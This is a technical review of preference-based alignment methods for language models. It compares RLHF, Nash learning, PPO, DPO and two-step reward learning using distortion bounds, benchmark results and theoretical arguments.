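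Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a method can do by this standard. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(k\,[u(x) - u(y)]\big),$$

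where $u$ is the user's utility and $k$, the same for everyone, says how reliably users choose the option they value more.

When users choose with some randomness, their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer, because users who hardly care choose almost at random. With $k = 4.6$, a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. In the first of the two cases above, the majority would choose A over B only 72% of the time. A would win 43% of all comparisons with B, so the Nash policy would choose B, the better answer.

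The information is incomplete, however. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

which is about 2.34 for $k = 4.6$. The proof describes a population whose labels are useless. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. A small group with a strong preference then exactly balances a large group with a weak one, and every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer is worth about 2.3 times as much as any other on average, but with many answers to choose from, a method can find it only by luck.

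Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, so at $k = 4.6$ it guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility. For standard RLHF without a KL constraint, the distortion is above $D$ and at most $D^2$, which is 5.5 here. With a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in $k$, and it has no upper limit if developers choose the two answers in a pair in a correlated way. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, so leaving out the reward network does not reduce it.

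The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve an answer that the policy can hardly use. Suppose most labels compare A or B with a popular answer C. The fitted reward model gets those comparisons roughly right but gets the rare comparison between A and B wrong. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL constraint keeps the trained policy from producing it often, so the policy has to choose between A and B using the wrong scores.

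Developers often draw the answers that raters compare from the reference policy itself, which rules out this particular mismatch. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can still exceed $D$ in that case, but they do not know how large it can get. They also analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can take any form. Their result supports Nash learning as protection against the worst case, but it does not show that Nash learning gives typical users better answers. In the Pell Grant example, if raters always choose the option they value more, the Nash policy leaves out the information, just as the Borda winner does.

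The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that uses users' votes to fit one Bradley–Terry score to each language model and ranks the models by score. Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking may depend heavily on which models the site pairs, and they note that it is designed to show new and highly ranked models more often.

### Separate answers for separate groups

A developer who knows something about the users need not choose a single winner. One method that Gölz and colleagues review, by Souradip Chakraborty and others, groups raters with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and then trains a single policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. If each group's scores in the 60/40 example run evenly from 1 for its favourite to 0 for its last choice, that policy would answer B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, giving both groups an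 average score of 0.67. Another method, by Sriyash Poddar and others, infers a hidden vector for each user from that user's choices and adapts the model to it. Both methods still use a learned reward, but they don't combine everyone's labels into a single score.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to groups that may overlap. For example, a user might be a student, a nurse and a Spanish speaker, but can receive only one answer. Ten groups allow up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, so training a separate policy for each combination would leave too few labels per policy. Their algorithm keeps one set of answer probabilities per group, blends the sets that apply to a user, and updates them after that user's single comparison.

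With enough labels, every group's distortion is at most $D$, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of labels required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups still need a lot of data. A group that makes up 1% of users contributes about 1% of the comparisons, so its error bound is roughly ten times that of the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL constraint lets the policy give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the policy does almost as well as the best single policy for that group. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, $D$ remains the best possible guarantee.

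Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure the results. Under the method, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The test was well suited to the method, because it had only four options and the simulation supplied the comparisons. A second study used six answers to one question, with ratings generated by a language model.

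## Language-model comparisons of PPO and DPO

PPO and DPO are designed to reach the same optimal policy, but trained language models only approximate it, and researchers have been comparing the results since 2023. The first comparisons favoured DPO and most later ones favoured PPO, but very few changed only the reward model.

### The first results favoured DPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023. In the most controlled one, GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, scoring more positive text higher. The team trained each method at several penalty strengths and plotted the true reward against the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. That version had no learned reward and therefore no reward errors,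 so DPO's lead over it came from how PPO searches for the best policy.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, and both methods started from the same GPT-J model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, it chose DPO's summary 54% of the time if its instructions asked for concision and 47% if they didn't. Changing the instructions therefore shifted the result by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between the methods when GPT-4 compared each with human-written summaries.

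On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did 26% of the time. PPO did worse even though it had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

The third task, dialogue, had no proper PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO-trained model but found no prompt or sampling setting that made it outperform the base Pythia model. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, which DPO matched or beat. The PPO model's failure to improve on its base model suggests that it was poorly trained, so these results left open how well PPO could do with more careful training.

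### What tuning does for PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO setups on APPS, a set of programming problems. Before any reinforcement learning, their 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A standard PPO setup lowered this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages (PPO's estimates of how much better an action did than expected) brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. The reward stayed the same throughout, so the 26-point increase from 18.0% to 44.4% came from the settings alone.

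The reward in these tests came from running the code, so the results don't measure the effects of learned rewards. DPO, trained over several rounds on pairs built from the same test results, reached only 34.2%, below its starting point. On the harder CodeContest problems, plain DPO produced meaningless fragments and solved nothing, while PPO solved 22.4% and the starting model 15.2%. Both methods had nearly perfect feedback, so the gap must come from how they train the policy. PPO's advantage also depended on scale. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% the model solved before training.

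The dialogue tests, which used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels, did involve learned rewards. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored DPO's answers 0.611 on average and PPO's 0.718. Tuning PPO made little difference here, since the standard setup already scored 0.706. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO's answer won 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

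The most lopsided result came from SafeRLHF, a dataset in which the labels put safety ahead of helpfulness. PPO's answers were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's only 55.4%. Xu and colleagues improved DPO without adding a reward model. Training the starting model on safe answers from the dataset before applying DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Dropping pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%, and then dropping pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8% but made the answers considerably less helpful. Most of the 44-point gap therefore came from a mismatch between the starting model and the labelled answers, and from the choice of training pairs.

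DPO is sensitive to this mismatch because its loss compares the policy with the reference policy only on answers in the labelled pairs. PPO samples answers from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, so it penalizes drift toward strange answers as soon as they appear. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both the learned reward and DPO overrated some answers that no label covered. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 11% to 23%, while PPO's penalty kept such answers rare.

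### The same labels for both methods

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data more closely. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on each of five datasets, using the same labels for both methods, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO for all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. In a paired test, this difference is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold.

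PPO and DPO differed more on individual skills than on average. PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 12 points higher. On the other four datasets combined, PPO scored slightly lower on safety. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to reason step by step on maths problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

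The choice of labels affected scores far more than the choice of method. Average scores for DPO-trained models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 training datasets. With the best dataset, UltraFeedback, DPO scored 61.0 and PPO scored 62.2. In UltraFeedback, a language model rates each answer on several qualities.

Enlarging the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback slightly, from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, rose from 53% to 58%. DPO has no separate reward model to enlarge, so comparing it with the PPO model that used the larger one mixes the effect of having a reward model with the effect of having a very large one.

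PPO can learn from unlabelled prompts, but this improved results in only some tests. When Ivison and colleagues gave PPO a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the training questions from GSM8k, without answers or preference labels, accuracy rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. But with a 13-billion-parameter reward model fitted to UltraFeedback, new kinds of prompt gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own, probably because the reward model judged unfamiliar questions badly. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mixture also did not raise the overall average.

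In a follow-up with Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1, PPO scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.8. The paper's text says DPO did better in this test, but PPO's scores are higher. Even when both methods use the same labels, PPO uses more computation, because it generates and scores new answers and trains a value network alongside the policy. Nobody has shown how DPO would perform with the same computing budget, spent, for example, on collecting and training on more pairs.

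### Direct does not mean offline

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change two things at once. PPO has a learned reward, and it also trains on-policy, meaning on answers that the current policy has just produced. Ordinary DPO has neither. The two properties are separable, as other methods show:

| | Answers from a fixed dataset | New answers from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels only | DPO | DPO with people labelling each new batch |
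| A learned model supplies scores or labels | DP3O | PPO; iterative DPO |

In iterative DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new labelled pair. DPO trains on these pairs, and the cycle repeats. Online DPO does this with a fresh batch at every training step. Both methods use DPO's loss, but the information from the raters first passes through a reward model, so they belong with the two-step methods in any comparison of what a reward model loses. In the SafeRLHF tests, iterative DPO raised the safety rate to 99.9% after four rounds, level with PPO, but its answers were much less helpful.

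Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training without PPO, using IPO's loss for both. The offline policy trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The online policy trained on its own new answers, labelled by a preference model fitted to those same pairs. The policies had 770 million parameters, and a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers pooled offline results over many settings but used a single setting online, which favoured offline training.

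They then tested whether online training does better because it sees a wider variety of answers. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained an offline policy on them. On three of the four datasets, this policy improved little, although it had seen exactly the same answers and labels. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that training works best when the pairs stay reasonably close to what the policy currently produces. An offline policy trained on better answers, generated by the final online policy, barely improved on its starting point. Drawing the pairs from the starting policy itself, which imitates the first stage of online training, did help.

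This is good evidence that on-policy sampling matters. But in every online run a learned preference model also supplied the labels, so the experiments cannot show how much that model contributed. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, come closer to separating the two. Their method, DP3O, fits an explicit preference model to the labels and then trains the policy on the original pairs, with no new answers. Where a rater chose one answer, DPO treats the choice as certain. DP3O uses a target between certainty and the model's estimate $\hat p$:

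$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\hat p = 0.6$, the policy learns to prefer the chosen answer with 70% probability. By the data processing inequality, $\hat p$ adds no information about the raters. It can still help because a single label does not show whether the choice was close, but a model fitted to all the labels can estimate that from similar pairs.

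The table shows results for Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF prompts, with a larger reward model as the rater. Each figure averages the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred answers. The second and third columns show results after the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random.

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
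| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closes half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO while training on the same fixed answers as DPO. An explicit model of preferences therefore accounts for some of the advantage that earlier work had attributed to on-policy data, at least when the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as they did here. DP3O took 1.6 hours to train, compared with 0.9 for DPO and 2.7 for iterative DPO.

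Using a learned preference model in the training loop can make the policy worse when the labels are very noisy, as the last column shows. With 45% of labels flipped, the preference model is only slightly better than chance, but iterative DPO treats its predictions as certain. After three rounds, the policy won only 17% of comparisons with the model it had started from. Plain DPO made little progress on the same labels but did much less damage. The ranking of the methods can therefore depend on label quality, which most comparisons hold fixed.

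### How well implicit rewards generalize

A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward could in principle score new answers and replace the separate reward model in iterative DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, fitted implicit and explicit rewards to the same labels, starting from the same networks of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as how often each reward ranked the preferred answer first. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of the comparisons between them. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The average difference in accuracy was only about 3 percentage points, with a maximum of 7.

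Two tests varied the prompts and the answers separately to find which kind of novelty caused the problem. In the first, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but a different language model wrote the answers. The explicit reward did better in both.

That finding and the 2023 result, in which DPO summarized unfamiliar news articles better than PPO, can both be true because the first concerns ranking and the second concerns writing. Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a policy ranked the labelled pairs and how well it wrote, so an inaccurate implicit reward is weak evidence that a policy is bad. Their online policies ranked slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly but wrote better answers than the offline policies, which ranked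 60–70% correctly.

The difference between explicit and implicit rewards matters more when the implicit reward has to supply labels. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO twice from the same DPO-trained Gemma 2B model, using an explicit reward to choose the preference pairs in one run and an implicit reward in the other. The starting model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test that corrects for response length. After two rounds, the model trained with the explicit reward won 13.9%, and the one trained with the implicit reward won 11.1%.

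Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, propose a mechanism. An explicit reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation $\phi$ of the answer. If training adjusts only the weights, a step on one labelled pair changes the score of any other answer $y'$ in proportion to

$$\big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big]^\top \phi(x,y').$$

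Answers that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so training that raises an explicit reward model's score for the chosen answer also raises its scores for paraphrases of that answer. DPO's implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability may not raise those of its synonyms.

Suppose a policy answers a question with "yes" 30% of the time, "sure" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 20%. A rater prefers "yes" to "no", and training raises the logit of "yes" (the score that the network converts into a probability) by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. The probabilities become 59% for "yes", 22% for "sure", 5% for "no" and 14% for "never". "Sure" and "never" have fallen by the same proportion, 28%, so the implicit reward still scores them equally. An explicit reward that represents "sure" much like "yes", and "never" much like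 "no", would have learned from the same label to score "sure" above "never".

Real networks share more between synonyms than this example does, so the effect is weaker in them. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the test answers were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones. Implicit rewards did about as well or better when only the subject matter changed. Lin and colleagues' datasets differ in both subject matter and wording.

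When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, an implicit reward could memorize them all, while an explicit reward built on the same network did no better than chance. An implicit reward can use a separate probability for every token in its vocabulary, which gives it far more freedom to fit chance patterns in the data.

The implicit reward can contain information that doesn't show up in the policy's ordinary answers. The optimal policy only reweights the reference policy, so an answer that was much more likely under the reference may remain more likely after training. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse of two answers 20 times as likely as the better one, and the better one has a reward 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy still makes the worse answer 2.7 times as likely. PPO has the same problem because it has the same optimum.

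*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) exploits this after training. At each step, the method picks, from the tokens that are plausible under the DPO-trained model, the one whose probability has grown most relative to the reference policy. With UltraFeedback labels and a Llama model, the average score from an independent "oracle" reward rose from 0.68 to 2.21, and the new answers beat DPO's ordinary ones 86% of the time. The method had the highest average score in all 24 combinations of dataset and model. No people judged these answers, but the results suggest that some of DPO's weakness comes from how the policy's learned preferences are used to generate answers.

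### Accurate rewards and good teachers

If explicit reward models help because they rank answers more accurately, more accurate ones should produce better policies. Ivison and colleagues tested this with four reward models that differed in size and training data. They measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, and how well it picked the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. They then used PPO to train a policy with each reward model.

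| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback labels | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed labels | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback labels | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed labels | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The most accurate reward model on RewardBench produced the worst policy, and the least accurate produced the second best. The policies differ by only 1.2 points, so their order may not be reliable, but nearly 19 points of extra reward-model accuracy did not produce a better policy. Choosing the best of 16 answers correctly predicted which reward model would produce the best policy, but not the order of the rest.

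One reason is that accuracy counts only whether the better answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning depends on how much higher. If a policy sets the probability of each answer through a logit, the slope of the average reward with respect to that logit is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Take two equally likely answers. If the better one scores 1 point higher, the slope for its logit is 0.25. If it scores 0.01 higher, the ranking is just as accurate and the slope is 0.0025, so training starts a hundred times more slowly. The KL penalty makes matters worse, because with $\beta = 0.1$ a gap of 0.01 justifies raising the better answer's odds by only 11%, however long training lasts.

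Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. When the rewards of the policy's own answers have low variance, the objective is nearly flat and training is very slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model can train the policy faster if it spreads the scores of those answers further apart. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem if the reward model separates answers in general but not the ones this policy tends to write. For the same reason, a reward model that works well for one policy may work poorly for another. Ivison and colleagues did not report reward variance, so it remains a possible explanation of their results. High variance doesn't guarantee quality, since training would also be fast with a reward that strongly favours long answers.

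A policy's gains also depend on the algorithm that uses the reward scores to train it. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's sampling with a direct calculation over a short list of candidate answers. The method reweights the candidates by the exponential of their learned rewards, as in the optimal-policy formula, and trains the policy to match the resulting weights. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. The researchers call this result preliminary and say that the proper comparison is with PPO using the same reward model, the same prompts and the same number of generated answers. Few published comparisons of language models meet that standard.

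### What developers use

In 2024, Xu and colleagues said that ChatGPT and Claude were trained using PPO with a learned reward, while Ivison and colleagues listed Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with DPO.

Technical reports from 2025 describe training in stages that use different kinds of feedback. The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of its Olmo 3 model on example answers, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where software can check the result. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes four stages, none of which used DPO: supervised training on a small set of worked examples, reinforcement learning on maths and code with rule-based checks, more supervised training, and a second round of reinforcement learning that added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

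Alibaba's Qwen3 report describes a similar order of training. The last stage combines rule-based rewards, a model that grades answers against a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preferences. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 combines automatically checkable rewards with rewards from the model itself, which judges answers against a written rubric. DeepSeek and Alibaba used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, which removes the need for a value network.

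In these recipes, a learned preference reward mostly scores qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone or helpfulness. Its influence on mathematics and code is therefore limited, because those answers are scored with tests or known solutions. The order of the stages also depended on cost, existing software and the kind of model each company wanted, and one cannot tell from a finished model how a different recipe would have turned out.

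## Why two steps won in a controlled summarization test

Most comparisons of PPO and DPO change the loss, the training data or the amount of tuning along with the reward model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same loss, labels and starting network, and the two-step method, which trains a reward model first, still produced better policies. This is puzzling because a reward model can only lose information about the raters, and because they had also proved that the two methods reach the same policy under ideal conditions.

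### Two theorems

The proofs treat a policy as a kind of reward model. Any policy gives each answer a score, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model because it builds the score token by token. An ordinary reward model is global because it gives the whole finished answer a single score.

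The first theorem assumes that local and global reward models can represent exactly the same scores, that every training step finds the exact optimum, and that there is no reference policy. An entropy bonus for varied answers replaces the KL penalty, as in CPL. Under these assumptions, two-step training gives the same policy as maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy whose scores make the labels most probable.

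Both methods fit the preference labels by maximizing the same Bradley–Terry likelihood over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same best scores. Writing the scores as log-probabilities doesn't change the maximum. The reinforcement-learning step then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum. For example, if a directly trained policy answers A 53% of the time, B 30% and C 17%, the matching rewards are the logarithms of those probabilities, −0.63, −1.20 and −1.77. Their exponentials are 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, which already sum to 1, so reinforcement learning ends at the same policy.

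This holds for any set of labels, however small or badly chosen, so scarce labels alone cannot give the two methods different sets of best policies. But if several scoring functions tie for the best fit to the labels, each method may pick a different policy from the same set.

The second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that two-step training and DPO agree. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the policies that fit the labels best among all conceivable policies, both with and without the reference policy in the loss. The optimal policy in the two-step method multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of the reward, and DPO has to represent this product directly. A network might be able to represent both factors but not their product, in which case the two methods can produce different approximations of the optimal policy.

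### The experiment

The task was to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues first trained each model on about 117,000 example summaries. At each size, both methods started from this trained model and used the same set of about 93,000 preference labels.

The direct method was ordinary DPO. The two-step method fitted a reward model to the labels and then ran one round of iterative DPO. Before this round of training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair.

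Both methods use DPO's loss, so PPO's many settings don't affect the comparison. The policy also learns only which of two summaries scored higher, so the result can't depend on the spread of the reward model's scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that spread affects how fast the policy learns.

GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with summaries written by people. The win rates are averages over three training runs.

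| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass through the labels | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Two-step, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-step, from the DPO-trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, the two-step method beats one-pass DPO by 6.4 points on the smaller model and 5.9 on the larger. Two-step training from the DPO-trained model beats two-pass DPO by 7.1 points. A single win rate on 600 posts has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of this size on one model would be only suggestive, but the two-step method leads on both. Swamy and colleagues also spent a long time tuning DPO, and its scores here are well above those in earlier work, so the lead is not due to a poorly tuned baseline.

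The two-step models might still have won because of biases in GPT-4o's judging. The 2025 preprint therefore includes a measure that needs no judge, which combines how well a policy fits the labels with its KL penalty. A round of two-step training after DPO improved this measure too, so DPO alone had not reached the best policy by a standard that Swamy and colleagues say both methods share. The theorems assume exact optimization, which this result shows the experiment didn't achieve. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimization was equally imperfect for both methods.

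The two-step policy also learned from the best and worst of 25 summaries, while a labelled pair may contain two summaries of nearly equal quality. Pairs with a clearer contrast could help DPO even if something other than the reward model ranked them.

### Explanations that did not hold up

Tang and colleagues concluded that answers from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that these answers add no new human judgement, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But that calculation requires summing over every possible summary, so sampling could still help in practice.

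A second possible explanation is DPO's weaker regularization, since it compares the policy with the reference policy only on labelled answers. Yuda Song and others, including Swamy, proved in 2024 that DPO therefore needs labels that cover a much wider range of answers than two-step methods need. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They note that adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO has not fully closed the gap in other work, and that SimPO, a direct method without a reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. They also point out that both methods in their experiment used the same regularizer. However, the same formula has more effect when the training pairs come from the current policy, because it then restrains the answers that the policy actually writes.

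On-policy samples might also make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information beyond the original preference data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts on which the policy wrote summaries for the reward model to rank. The win rate barely changed, rising from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.

They also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data. The original labels compare summaries from many models, so they built a narrower dataset in which the 1.4-billion-parameter starting model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. If variety explained the two-step method's lead, the lead should have shrunk on this dataset. Two-step training still led, winning 58.8% of comparisons when it began from the starting model and 65.2% when it began from the DPO-trained model, compared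 with 56.8% for DPO.

Swamy and colleagues emphasize the last figure, which is 8.4 points above DPO. But it includes an extra round of training, and they report no two-pass DPO run on these labels. With equal training, the lead was 2.0 points, down from 6.4 on the original data. They expected a near-tie in that comparison, because the two-step method merely replaces GPT-4o's labels on the starting model's summaries with the reward model's imitation of them. That is a fair reading, yet it also suggests that DPO does much better when its pairs come from the policy it is training. (GPT-4o also judged the results, so labels from GPT-4o may have raised DPO's score for a different reason.)

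The explanation the researchers could not reject is that separate reward models generalize better to new answers. They trained the same network as three kinds of reward: DPO's implicit reward, a local reward without the reference policy, and a global reward. In that order, the 1.4-billion-parameter versions had likelihoods of 0.526, 0.567 and 0.593 on held-out labels, where guessing would give 0.5. The larger versions had 0.545, 0.598 and 0.610. When the researchers used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, the global one did best for large enough samples and DPO's implicit reward did worst.

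Dropping the reference policy produced more than half of the improvement from DPO's reward to the global one, before scoring changed from token-level to whole-answer. The training settings also differed, because the global reward model had ten times the learning rate of the other two and half the batch size, so it took twice as many steps. Swamy and colleagues had chosen the lower rate because it gave better DPO policies, but it may not give the best implicit rewards. Even if the difference in generalization is real, as they say, it needs an explanation, since all three rewards start from the same network and learn from the same labels.

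### Judging may be easier than writing

Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a computer can quickly check whether two large prime numbers multiply to a given number, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find those primes from the number alone. This difference is called a generation-verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues propose that summarization has one.

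If so, summarization resembles the opening section's maze because the labels may be enough to teach a network a fairly simple rule for judging summaries, but too few to teach it how to write them token by token. A two-step method considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to choose among all the policies its network can represent. If the raters' true standard is simple, the smaller set still contains the right policy, and finding it takes fewer labels.

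A third theorem makes this precise for any subset of reward models, such as the simple ones. Fitting a reward within the subset and then optimizing it gives the same policy as fitting the labels directly, provided that the direct method may choose only policies that are optimal for rewards in the subset and the policy network can represent all of them. Swamy and colleagues know of no way to impose this restriction on the direct method other than learning a simple reward first.

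The two-step method's advantage comes from assuming that the raters' standards are simple, not from additional information about the raters, so it doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. If their standards are complicated, the assumption could exclude the right policy.

### Tests that shrink the gap

Swamy and colleagues first looked for signs that judging summaries is easier than writing them. They used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries generated by either a small or a large policy. The size of the reward model barely affected the quality of the chosen summary, but summaries chosen from the larger policy were better throughout.

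This fits the hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence. A larger policy has learned more from pretraining, which would help it write whether or not writing is the harder function to learn. The 25 summaries also came from low-temperature sampling, which tends to make them alike, so there may have been little difference in quality for a better reward model to detect. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did help when they optimized much harder.

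They then changed the task in two ways that should remove the gap. If the hypothesis is right, the two-step method should lose its lead.

In the first test, the models wrote two-word summaries. A policy that writes a single token needs no planning because it can turn each possible token's reward directly into a probability, and two-word summaries come close to that case. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, labelled them and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The starting model won 6.3% of comparisons, DPO won 21.9%, and further two-step training won 23.2%. The two-step training gained 1.3 points over DPO, compared with 9.6 points on full-length summaries.

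The second test made summaries harder to judge by scoring them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a summary's words appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. The models had no access to the reference for the post they were summarizing. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need the text of every reference, and a policy with the same information could copy the references. DPO scored 0.354, further two-step training 0.352, and a second pass of DPO 0.358, so the two-step method's advantage disappeared.

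The hypothesis predicts both results, but so do other explanations. A policy that writes two words has few chances to drift from the labelled answers, so poor regularization would also do less damage. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model did not have access to the reference that determined the score, and a poor reward model would be useless for any two-step method. That test also gave DPO pairs made from the best and worst of 25 summaries by the starting model. In the main experiment only the two-step method had such pairs, so giving them to DPO could by itself have eliminated the difference between the methods.

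The preprint contains another test, which Swamy and colleagues left out of the version they submitted to ICLR. They trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the labels, and the two-step method's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. If the method wins because it needs fewer labels, its lead should shrink as labels accumulate and vanish with enough of them. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns a more complicated rule as labels accumulate, though one still simpler than its policy, and that the full dataset is far too small to determine how to write a good summary. This is possible, but the result doesn't provide much support for the hypothesis that the two-step method wins because it needs fewer labels.

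### How a reward can be simpler in the same network

Older arguments for learning a reward depend on the assumption that the set of possible rewards is much smaller than the set of possible policies. That assumption fails here, because the reward model and the policy share an architecture and have almost the same number of weights.

Swamy and colleagues answer that the function a network learns is what matters. In practice, networks trained by gradient descent tend to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one, even when they are far larger than the function requires. They list several proposed reasons for this without committing to one. The theorems are consistent with this tendency because they don't specify which of several equally good solutions training will find.

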